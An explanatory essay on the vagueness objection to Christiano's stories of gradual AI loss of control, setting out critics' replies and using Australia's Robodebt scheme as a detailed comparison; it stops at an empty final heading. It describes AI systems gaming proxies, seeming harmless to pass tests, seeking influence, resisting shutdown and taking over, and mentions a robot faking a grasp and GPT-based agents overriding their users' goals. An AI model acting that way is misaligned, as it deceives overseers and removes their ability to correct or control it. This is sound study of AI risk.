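# The vagueness objection to gradual AI loss-of-control stories

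## What do the stories of gradual loss of control say?

The vagueness objection is a criticism of one family of arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Older accounts of AI catastrophe describe a powerful system that surprises its makers and seizes control within a short time. Since 2019, several researchers have described a slower route. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems, which pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want or build up influence of their own. People gradually lose control, often with no single moment when anyone could point to the loss. Critics object that these stories are vague and leave out who deploys which system, which decisions go wrong, and why people fail to correct the errors.

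The usual starting point is *What failure looks like*, a short post from March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In it, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told two connected stories. They rely on a few ideas that he mostly assumed his readers already knew.

### Intent alignment, training and proxies

An AI system has intent alignment when it is trying to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an assistant buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. He is still aligned with her in this sense, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. An assistant who uses the errand for his own ends is not aligned with her, even if he knows her tastes perfectly. Christiano's two stories describe what he expects to happen if people fail to build AI systems with intent alignment.

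The second idea is training by trial and error. In machine learning, engineers choose a score, called the training objective, instead of writing rules for the system to follow. They then run a procedure that makes many small adjustments to the system and keeps those that raise the score. The result is a policy, a way of acting in whatever situation the system meets. In the discussion under his post, Christiano described the methods as "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". A related method is to consider many possible actions and take the one a model predicts will work.

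Either way somebody needs a score, and most of what people care about does not come with one. So they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they actually want, such as reported crime for crime. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on training systems from human judgements of their behaviour, describes a small case. The researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The proxy was the approval of the people judging it, which the robot could get without grasping the object. The researchers fixed this particular failure by adding visual cues to the scene.

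### Part I: the whimper

Part I begins with Bob, a voter, and Alice, a candidate. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work, or can build a good model of his behaviour and search for the action that wins his vote. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her election would bring about the kind of society he wants, is a different sort of task. Christiano argues that the helper cannot do it by trial and error, and has to understand what she is doing, why it would turn out well, and how to learn from new data.

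He draws the same contrast between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life, and between increasing their wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources. In each pair, the first goal is easy to measure over a short time and the second is hard to measure. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and institutions already favour them. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it can search enormous numbers of strategies, but only for goals that can be measured.

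Tobias Baumann, replying to the post, asked why powerful AI would make matters worse than they are in human organisations, which constantly pursue measurable targets. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of a few techniques of this trial-and-error kind. He agreed that AI need not have an advantage at easily measured goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

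In Christiano's account, people can still steer society for now by thinking and talking about the future they want. As reasoning honed by trial and error outstrips human reasoning, their influence weakens, and optimisation towards measurable goals steers society instead. People try to harness this new power by building proxies for the things they value. Christiano gives four examples of how the proxies then diverge from those things.

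| Setting | What the proxy rewards | What it eventually amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | Profit, as the measure of value to consumers | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion, theft |
| Investors | Ownership of ever more profitable companies, and a belief that the profits are changing the world | Advisers who manipulate investors into thinking they have had an effect |
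| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security | A false sense of security, concealed failures, coercion of citizens |
| Legislation | The appearance of solving problems and helping constituents | Damage to people's ability to perceive problems, and ever more convincing narratives |

At first, people notice when a proxy goes wrong. They improve it and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation and abuse, much as OpenAI's researchers did with the robot hand. Then the system of proxies and restrictions grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it directly. They have to use trial and error, which requires its own measure of success, so the process of fixing proxies comes to pursue another easily measured objective, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually any large attempt at reform faces the combined opposition of millions of automated optimisers,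 each with a simple goal.

In Christiano's story, there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem, and there may be strong populist pushes for reform, but these are mostly badly aimed. A few states may really slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily, and appearing prosperous is one of the things the system is optimising for. Intellectual elites genuinely disagree about whether things are going badly, because for a while people really are getting richer, and in the short run the forces taking control away from humans look much like corporate lobbying or an ordinary conflict of interest between an official and the public. Some will argue, with reason, that the AI systems' purposes are hardly worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

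Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". Human reasoning can no longer compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, people in positions of power have less and less control, and current human values end up as one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

Christiano later clarified that he does not imagine machines killing people during Part I. He thinks even developers who fail at alignment could probably train systems not to do this, for instance by having them choose actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The serious problem would be facts too complicated for anyone to see in the videos. He also wrote in the discussion that Part I describes the last moments when people could still have done something, that an onlooker might find the period quite brief, and that he expected an outright takeover by machines to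 follow, perhaps about a year later. He said the post's most misleading sentence was its closing image for Part I, of humanity spreading through the stars with diluted values.

### Part II: the bang

Part II is about influence-seeking, which is behaviour that preserves or expands a system's own power, whatever task someone gave it. Christiano's everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. These tend to increase their own influence, so they can dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them.

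"Influence" here means more than persuasion. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the wording led readers to overlook military force, and Christiano replied that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant. He also accepted that phrases such as "lots of obvious destruction" understated the end state.

According to the argument, training would produce such systems because it searches through a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. Once the policies in the search understand the world well enough, some of them may aim at influence, and these will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. When a reader found this step circular, Christiano replied with a simpler example. A competent policy that wants, in the very long run, to produce paperclips can reason that good training scores will help it do so, and then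 produce good scores. The training procedure keeps this policy because it selects on scores alone.

Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gives a consideration on each side. A wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seekers may be more common among the possible policies. On the other hand, training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing well before it became sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This only partly reassures him, because if the system still understood its goal imperfectly at that point, a slight increase in influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. He thinks it very plausible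 that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

Christiano argues that influence-seeking behaviour is also hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence, and a careless test for niceness can make things worse. He calls all efforts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems", and holds that they work only while the suppressor knows or understands more than the thing it is suppressing. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the immune systems as well, and machine learning then puts those under the same pressure towards seeking influence. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on the details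 of present-day training. The reasoning could happen inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and the trial and error could come from engineers tinkering with an automated company.

Early in the story, influence-seeking systems gain ground by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give officials policy advice sensible enough that they ask for more. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resisting shutdown after its bad behaviour is exposed. People broadly understand the danger but cannot say how large it is, and a remedy may be expensive, so they may not respond seriously until they get a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms everybody.

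At some point society becomes unable to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, influence-seeking systems benefit from cooperating with existing institutions, but now they have more to gain from their position after a collapse. Christiano expects the break to come during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock and make it larger. This puts more systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes as the usual incentives break down. He calls this "going out with a bang". He thinks it differs from an ordinary accident or war because it leaves behind a number of powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot remove.

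Christiano also allows for an ending with no visible catastrophe. Governments automate the police, the bureaucracy and the armed forces until control over them depends on machinery with many moving parts, and one day military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. They panic and respond forcefully, but the response runs into the same problem. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Christiano described a similar predicament in which people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves. They have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried to undo the changes. He said that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world by then would not want the changes undone.

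Zack M. Davis, reviewing the post a year or so later, read Part II as the "treacherous turn" of older takeover stories, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, except that the turn happens piecemeal, in many systems across society.

### What the account assumes and disclaims

Both parts assume that AI is in wide use across society before anything goes irreversibly wrong, which assumes that progress is not too fast. Christiano writes that with a fast enough "takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities), his expectations move back towards the stereotyped story, with much the same problems playing out inside one AI laboratory. He thinks faster progress makes everything worse, but he is worried even if the change takes several years. He explained in the comments that he chose the slower setting to show failure under something like business as usual, so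 that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as war.

The stories also cover only the cases in which people fail to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and Christiano's median expectation was that they would succeed. The stories leave out many other dangers. When Wei Dai listed further scenarios, including AI-powered persuasion that drives people effectively insane, Christiano classed some as aggravating factors and others as separate problems that intent alignment would not by itself remove.

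Christiano writes that none of the post's concerns are novel. Near the end, he adds that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known later version of the slow story is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast it with abrupt takeover in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses it as one of two scenarios to represent all gradual accounts. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as an expansion of Christiano's whimper. Unlike Part II, it needs no AI that seeks power. Institutions keep replacing people because AI does the work better or more cheaply,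 and Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process.

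## What do critics say is missing from them?

Much of the criticism of gradual loss-of-control stories began in the comments under *What failure looks like*, and some of it came from researchers who take the danger of AI seriously. Most of the complaints are that the stories leave out who deploys which system, which decisions go wrong, and why people don't correct the errors. An inquiry into a collapsed bridge, by comparison, would name the engineer, the bad calculation and the inspection that missed it, and anyone who doubted the findings could check each one.

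### Two passages from the 2019 account

In Christiano's law-enforcement example, AI helps reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, and eventually does so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

"Law enforcement" could mean a town police department that rents a tool for sorting complaints, or an interior ministry that runs patrols, prosecutions and crime statistics through one system. A bad score would do far more damage in the ministry. Christiano also lists types of wrongdoing but describes no particular decision. He doesn't say whether an officer deletes a complaint or alters a figure on the system's advice, or whether the system does it unasked.

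It is harder still to see why nobody corrects the errors, because crime leaves traces outside police records. Hospitals treat injuries, insurers pay out for burglaries, and victims talk to journalists. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked how the AI would stop surveys and studies from revealing the true extent of police failures. He also asked why police departments would give AI systems enough power to act against the departments' wishes. Christiano's general answer is that the proxies eventually become too complex for people to repair, but he doesn't explain why an ordinary survey wouldn't reveal police failures.

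Donald Hobson, commenting on *What failure looks like*, supplied the sort of detail the example lacks by describing a specific bad decision and a reason to expect that people would correct it. A system meant to cut crime rates might lengthen the crime report form so that fewer people finish it. Reported crime would fall, and people would quickly work out why. Hobson thought such a system would have to go through many rounds of failure and repair before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and that several public failures would make people slower to deploy the next one.

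The other passage is the cascading automation failure in Part II, in which a local shock spreads from a few automated systems to many. Christiano names possible triggers, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, but not the systems, which might be trading programs, hospital rotas or armed drones. "Failing" could mean that a program stops working or that it takes control of a port. He says that unaided people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines, but he does not say what would stop them from repairing the systems or running things by hand for a week. If a storm tripped the automatic protection at one electricity substation, the load could shift to its neighbours and trip them too, leaving a whole region without power for two days. The passage describes such a blackout fairly well, even though the blackout would not be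 a catastrophe.

Ngo picked out the same passage. When he went back to the post to quote its examples of influence-seeking agents, he found that "it's all very vague". He wrote that the passage did not narrow his expectations about what the automated systems were doing, or distinguish shocks that society could recover from and those it could not. He asked whether AI would need to control the armed forces before a failure became irrecoverable, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He ended by lowering the probability he gave the scenario.

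Christiano does distinguish his catastrophe from an ordinary accident by the influence-seeking systems that remain afterwards. This criterion rules out the power cut, but only once the power cut is over. Someone watching the first few hours could not tell which kind of event it was, which was Ngo's point.

### Vague or abstract?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the post was light on concrete details but still nominated it for LessWrong's review of 2019 posts. He found even its "abstract stories" much more compelling as descriptions of the future than the usual stories, which he thought describe what happens if people ignore the problem. He thought Part II in particular was a good abstract description of the kind of scenario he was trying to avert.

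An abstract claim omits particulars but still rules some events out, whereas a vague claim leaves open which events would fit it. "Any lorry over forty tonnes will bring this bridge down" is abstract. It doesn't specify a lorry or a date, but a fifty-tonne lorry crossing safely would refute it. "This bridge isn't fit for modern traffic" is vague because almost anything that happened on the bridge would be consistent with it.

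The argument about influence-seeking in Part II does fairly well on this test. Christiano names no company or model, but he does claim that influence-seeking policies will score well in training once they understand the world well enough, and that careless tests for good behaviour will make matters worse. If simple tests kept exposing such systems as they grew more capable, that would count against his argument. The cascade does badly, for the reasons Ngo gave.

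Part I is harder to tell apart from the present. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, asked whether it described a future AI catastrophe or just current events. He thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything that a short-term feedback loop cannot measure. Tobias Baumann likewise called the problems perennial, thought advanced AI might make them better or worse, and suggested doing without tales of doom altogether. Christiano had expected some of this, which is why he drew a comparison with corporate lobbying. His story differs from the present in claiming that correction stops working at some point. That claim rules something out, but he doesn't say how to recognise that point, so a reader in 2019 could believe that it was decades away or had already passed.

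Critics were still making this complaint in 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that AI safety researchers offer "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites them. They were criticizing the whole community, not Christiano's post. Lacking a standard text is also different from being unfalsifiable, the charge in their title, because a critic can still refute scattered, abstract claims one at a time, even if doing so is a nuisance.

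A story can also be vague about some things and clear about others. Readers of the 2019 account filled in the actors, the steps and the end state themselves, often in different ways.

### The actors

In a later survey of AI risks, Ngo read Part I as a story about narrow AI, meaning systems trained for particular tasks on easily measured scores, with no general ability to plan and act on goals of their own. In this story, competition pushes organisations into using these systems until the harm adds up to a catastrophe. Ngo objected that extortion and long-running concealment seem to require general reasoning over long periods, and he asked how anyone would train a narrow system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. He argued that a system that could keep outwitting creative human opposition would have to be roughly as general as a person. But people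 could then probably train it to follow loosely worded instructions, so there would be less reason to expect it to chase crude measures.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw that distinction and did not think he had said anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail. People are the ones who proceed by trial and error, because they choose among systems whose workings they don't understand. Ngo added a note to his post saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed the section. He also told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it.

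The missing detail mattered here because it determines which objection applies. If the systems are narrow, the doubt is whether they could do so much harm, and if they are general, it is about what goals they would learn. Ngo expected that training on a wide range of instructions would most naturally produce a system that follows instructions. Christiano thought "do things the instruction-giver would rate highly" was at least as natural a lesson, and that a system that had learned it might well score better in training. They did not settle this, and they could only begin to argue about it once Christiano had said what kind of system he meant.

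Part II has a similar gap, because Christiano's text leaves open how powerful each influence-seeking system is. Soon after the post appeared, Ngo argued that the most influential of these systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He compared them to world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at once, the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered with China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without, he thought, especially strong coordination. Ngo replied that it depends on how powerful each system is. Coordinating a successful catastrophe against the opposition of other systems seemed difficult to him if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

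### The steps

One objection to Part I, from the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, uses a story about a diet. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his meals, and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the IBM 701 computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

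Grue_Slinky argued that people try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it solves the wrong problem, and stop using it there. Computers did not make anybody forget love or justice, although neither can be put into an algorithm. Grue_Slinky added that a lot of machine learning was already in use by the end of the 2010s with no visible sign of Part I, and asked why ease of measurement should be the weakness that matters. Deep learning also needed huge datasets and was poor at learning about cause and effect, and presumably someone could write a disaster story about either weakness.

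People replying to Grue_Slinky pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas a system that acts in the world can do unexpected things before anybody realises. One thought that Part I applied only once AI was responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, which has no real precedent. Another offered social media as evidence, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that algorithms trained to increase clicks make their users more predictable. The same commenter also reported Yann LeCun's answer that Facebook had changed its approach a while before.

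Vinegar is also an easy error to catch, since nobody can drink 500 gallons of it. The errors Christiano has in mind damage people's ability to see that anything is wrong. But a system would have to learn to hide its errors, and its early attempts would probably be about as obvious as the vinegar, which is close to what Hobson said about the crime report form. So the diet is decent evidence about the early stage of the story, when Christiano agrees that people notice problems and fix them, but weak evidence about the later stage. The story most needs to explain the step between them, where noticing and fixing stop working.

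Carl Shulman thought the middle of the story was unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely undo things like manipulation for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Shah expected even Part I to be solved by default, because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. A commenter called SoerenMind was less sure, since somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, and asking them would help only if people could check their solutions.

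About two years after the post, Ngo asked Christiano why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they could keep working and keep failing, because the problem might be very hard, the effort might be poor, or, above all, the change might come too quickly. He thought it quite plausible that massive investment in alignment would not arrive until five to ten years before a "singularity", a period of explosive technological change, which would not leave enough time. Eventually, he said, people would try to replace the systems already in use and fail. This answers the question of why nobody corrects the errors, but it rests on an assumption about speed that readers could easily miss in the original post, where Christiano says he would be scared even if the change took several years. Later writers tried to include such answers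 in the story itself.

### The end state

Shulman's main complaint was about how the story ends. He thought the phrasing of *What failure looks like* systematically misled readers into believing that no robot armies seize control of the world in it, and he quoted a write-up by the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews as evidence. Matthews wrote that Christiano's first scenario is one of human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. In his account of the second, society breaks down and the machines that caused the breakdown remain, good at persuading people and still giving advice that some will follow. Matthews had taken "influence" to mean social influence, the kind a startup founder needs with investors. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake and that his choice of word probably encouraged it.

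Shulman suggested that Christiano had focused so much on how the world gets onto a bad path that he had not made clear where it leads. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, but he stood by his image of military leaders who issue an order and find it ignored. He had left the armies in the background because he expected easier kinds of failure to come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity in a clean war. He thought that stressing the easier failures could make unity look like a solution when it was only a stopgap, while stressing the army could distract from the fact that people would be in trouble with or without one. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, did not think an army was necessary. She could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly by persuasion, with the physical elimination of people as an afterthought.

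Readers also disagreed about what life would be like in Part I. One person who replied to Grue_Slinky pictured a world in which everyone alive has a great life but little control over the future, so that each moment is better than today. None of the roughly six people this person had mentioned the idea to, all at least interested in AI safety, shared it. They had all found Part I convincing as a world that is worse than today's from moment to moment. Ben Pace, who condensed the post and its comments for LessWrong readers, wrote that people's lives would be miserable while the statistics showed otherwise. He warned that he had probably made most of his errors where he tried to be more concrete than the original.

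These readers knew the field and read the text closely. If they disagreed about whether it describes a pleasant world or a miserable one, the text is vague about its end state, not merely abstract.

### Hanson's objection from economics

The same uncertainty lies behind the best-known exchange about the post. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) read Christiano as claiming that AI would leave people far worse off than before, on an apocalyptic scale. He thought this did not fit what economists know about principals and agents.

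A principal is someone who pays an agent to do something. Suppose a shop owner hires a manager and cannot tell whether bad weather or his laziness caused a slow week. She may have to offer a bonus large enough to make hard work worthwhile for him. An agency rent is whatever he earns beyond what she would have to pay if she could watch him all day. An agency failure occurs when she gets less of what she wanted because she cannot watch him.

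Hanson thinks rents and failures plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the size of the activity. If an owner loses a tenth of the value to agency problems, she keeps 90 out of 100, and when the business is ten times larger she keeps 900 out of 1,000. More capable agents would make her worse off in absolute terms only if her losses grew much faster than the business, from 10 to more than 910 in this example. Economists have found that agency is harder when information is hidden, results are noisy, or agents are impatient, difficult to replace, or able to coordinate easily, but they have not found that smarter agents are more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are typically modest.

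Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers, and suspects the child would do better. He accepts that AI might be special in some way that changes this, but says that anyone who believes so has to argue for it. He also doubts that it makes sense to work on such problems so long before their details are known.

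Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put Hanson's objection to Christiano, who said that his story did not require extremely high agency rents. He said the rents make AI systems collectively richer, so that people, once the only superpower, now have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. If human wealth grows from 100 to 300 while AI systems' wealth grows from nothing to 900, people are three times as rich but hold only a quarter of the total. If influence over the long-run future depends on shares of wealth, people have lost most of it, and they could lose the rest in a conflict.

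The loss that worries Christiano happens after the job is done. Carlier and Davidson illustrate the point with an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer. The shooting is very bad for the employer, but it is not an agency rent, and economists who study rents do not study what agents do with the money. Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano's post had not made clear that people end up richer in absolute terms.

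Overall, Carlier and Davidson found that existing research offers little evidence for or against Christiano's story. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who is less capable than the agent. After a long search that included asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, an economist they consulted, said that such models are possible but that the questions economists ask have seldom called for them. Another economist, Daniel Garrett, described a principal who pays for lower carbon dioxide emissions without knowing that a certain chemical reaction would achieve this and indirectly kill everyone, so she could end up paying for that reaction. Garrett thought economists might give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Small changes in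 the assumptions of agency models can also change their results.

Hanson's remark that nobody has found smarter agents to be worse carries less weight because hardly anybody has studied agents who are smarter than their principals. Hanson protested that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He had only said where the burden of argument lay, and the conclusions of any theory in any field, he added, depend on its assumptions. He seems right about the burden. Christiano's reply removes the conflict with economics by adding a claim that economics does not support either, that AI systems will eventually use what they have gained in ways that go against people. Part II gives a much fuller argument for that claim than Part I does alone.

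Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, criticized the example of the child monarch. He noted that Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed, and he listed other rulers who lost their thrones to the people meant to serve them. One reader replied that these cases would show that the gap in wisdom makes things worse only if child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did. Armstrong also argued, more generally, that economists assume courts and other institutions can punish a cheating agent, but powerful AI might escape them. Carlier and Davidson answered that people would promptly notice if they could not enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using those systems. But another reader pointed out that Christiano and his critics disagree partly about whether people would notice and stop.

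Since then, researchers have begun to study agency problems in particular AI systems. In a comment under Hanson's post, one of the researchers described a July 2023 experiment in which S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave simple online shopping tasks to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agents built on each model overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies principal-agent theory and the law of agency to systems that already browse the internet and work as assistants with limited human involvement.

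Hanson and Christiano agree that AI could become rich only through agency rents, because the owners of the systems would otherwise take the proceeds. It therefore matters what kind of system could keep a rent. Carlier and Davidson note that some AI systems will be switched off after each use, which limits what they could save. Others might put money in a bank, buy computer hardware or win influence over people. Since people will own AI systems at least at first, Carlier and Davidson suggest looking at historical cases in which slaves earned rents.

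## What would a complete answer look like?

Critics of the 2019 account ask for more detail but rarely say how much would be enough. One way to judge is to look at a harmful automated system that investigators have already explained. Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents from the government. In the preface and overview of its findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes explains who deployed the system, which decisions went wrong, and why the errors lasted for years.

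### Who deployed it, and which decisions went wrong

The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran the scheme, but it needed the agreement of the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed in February 2015 that officials should develop the idea, and Cabinet approved it the next month. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

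DHS had compared welfare records with tax records for years. Staff used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, contact the recipients, and ask employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, DHS planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the income the employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging, and raised a debt wherever the average implied an overpayment. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

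Mia is an imaginary student, and the figures here are made up to keep the sums easy. She works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she stops work, starts a course and claims a student benefit of $500 a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings for the remaining 13 fortnights. In this example, students can earn $400 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents of it for each extra dollar.

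Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 during the year. The system divides this by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was studying. At that income her benefit should have been $300 lower (half of the $600 above the limit), so over 13 fortnights she seems to owe $3,900. The scheme also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which brings her bill to $4,290. She owes nothing, even though her employer's figure was correct, because all her reports were correct too.

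Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a year much like Mia's. She told the royal commission that she had worked full time for six months and then claimed a student payment while she studied. An analysis of DSS data, described on Austaxpolicy, found that fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments who had earnings had a stable income across the financial year. The figure was around 5 per cent for people on the main unemployment payment.

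The scheme became fully operational in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with. The government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Wider counts of the people affected range from 433,000 in Jones's *Fearful and forceless* to more than 500,000 victims in the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

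### Why the errors lasted

The first reason is that DHS moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Mia would have had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved and never got the letter. In the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the system raised debts against those who didn't. Logging on could be just as bad, because someone who confirmed that the annual total was right, as the letter instructed, got no warning that the system would then average it. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

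Officials also kept legal warnings from having any effect. In late 2014 DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The briefing ministers received in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change, but by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. The proposal didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, wrote draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

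The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) names the officials behind two of these decisions. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Commission referred nobody for prosecution because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

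The Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, had opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017. DSS gave him new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law, and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and falsely said DHS had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used his report against journalists, opposition politicians, charities and a Senate committee, which made the outcome worse than if he had never investigated.

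Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. The judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, recounts that between 2016 and 2022 tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. But the tribunal held these hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The department never appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which usually did publish its decisions. The reason given in one May 2018 recommendation against an appeal was that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

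When a recipient won at the tribunal, the department recalculated her debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, had ruled as early as March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), he said the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the false debts. The official who ran DHS's internal reviews admitted at the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

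The public had known since the end of 2016 that something was wrong. Newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with demonstrably false debts, and the national body for welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, and restarted it after the Ombudsman's report. Donald Hobson expected people to see through a crude proxy quickly. With Robodebt they did so within about three months of the full launch, but the government took almost three more years to stop.

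### What stopped it

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers told DHS in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. In November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on that basis alone. The refunds followed in 2020, after a class action had begun.

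Kyrou thinks the tribunal could have dealt with the problem by March 2017 under the rules Parliament was then considering. Those rules would require the tribunal to publish important decisions and report systemic problems, and would let it compel a department to attend a hearing. He acknowledges that the department could still have avoided a ruling by settling. His argument depends on knowing exactly where correction broke down, and that level of detail makes an account useful for prevention.

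### Horizon

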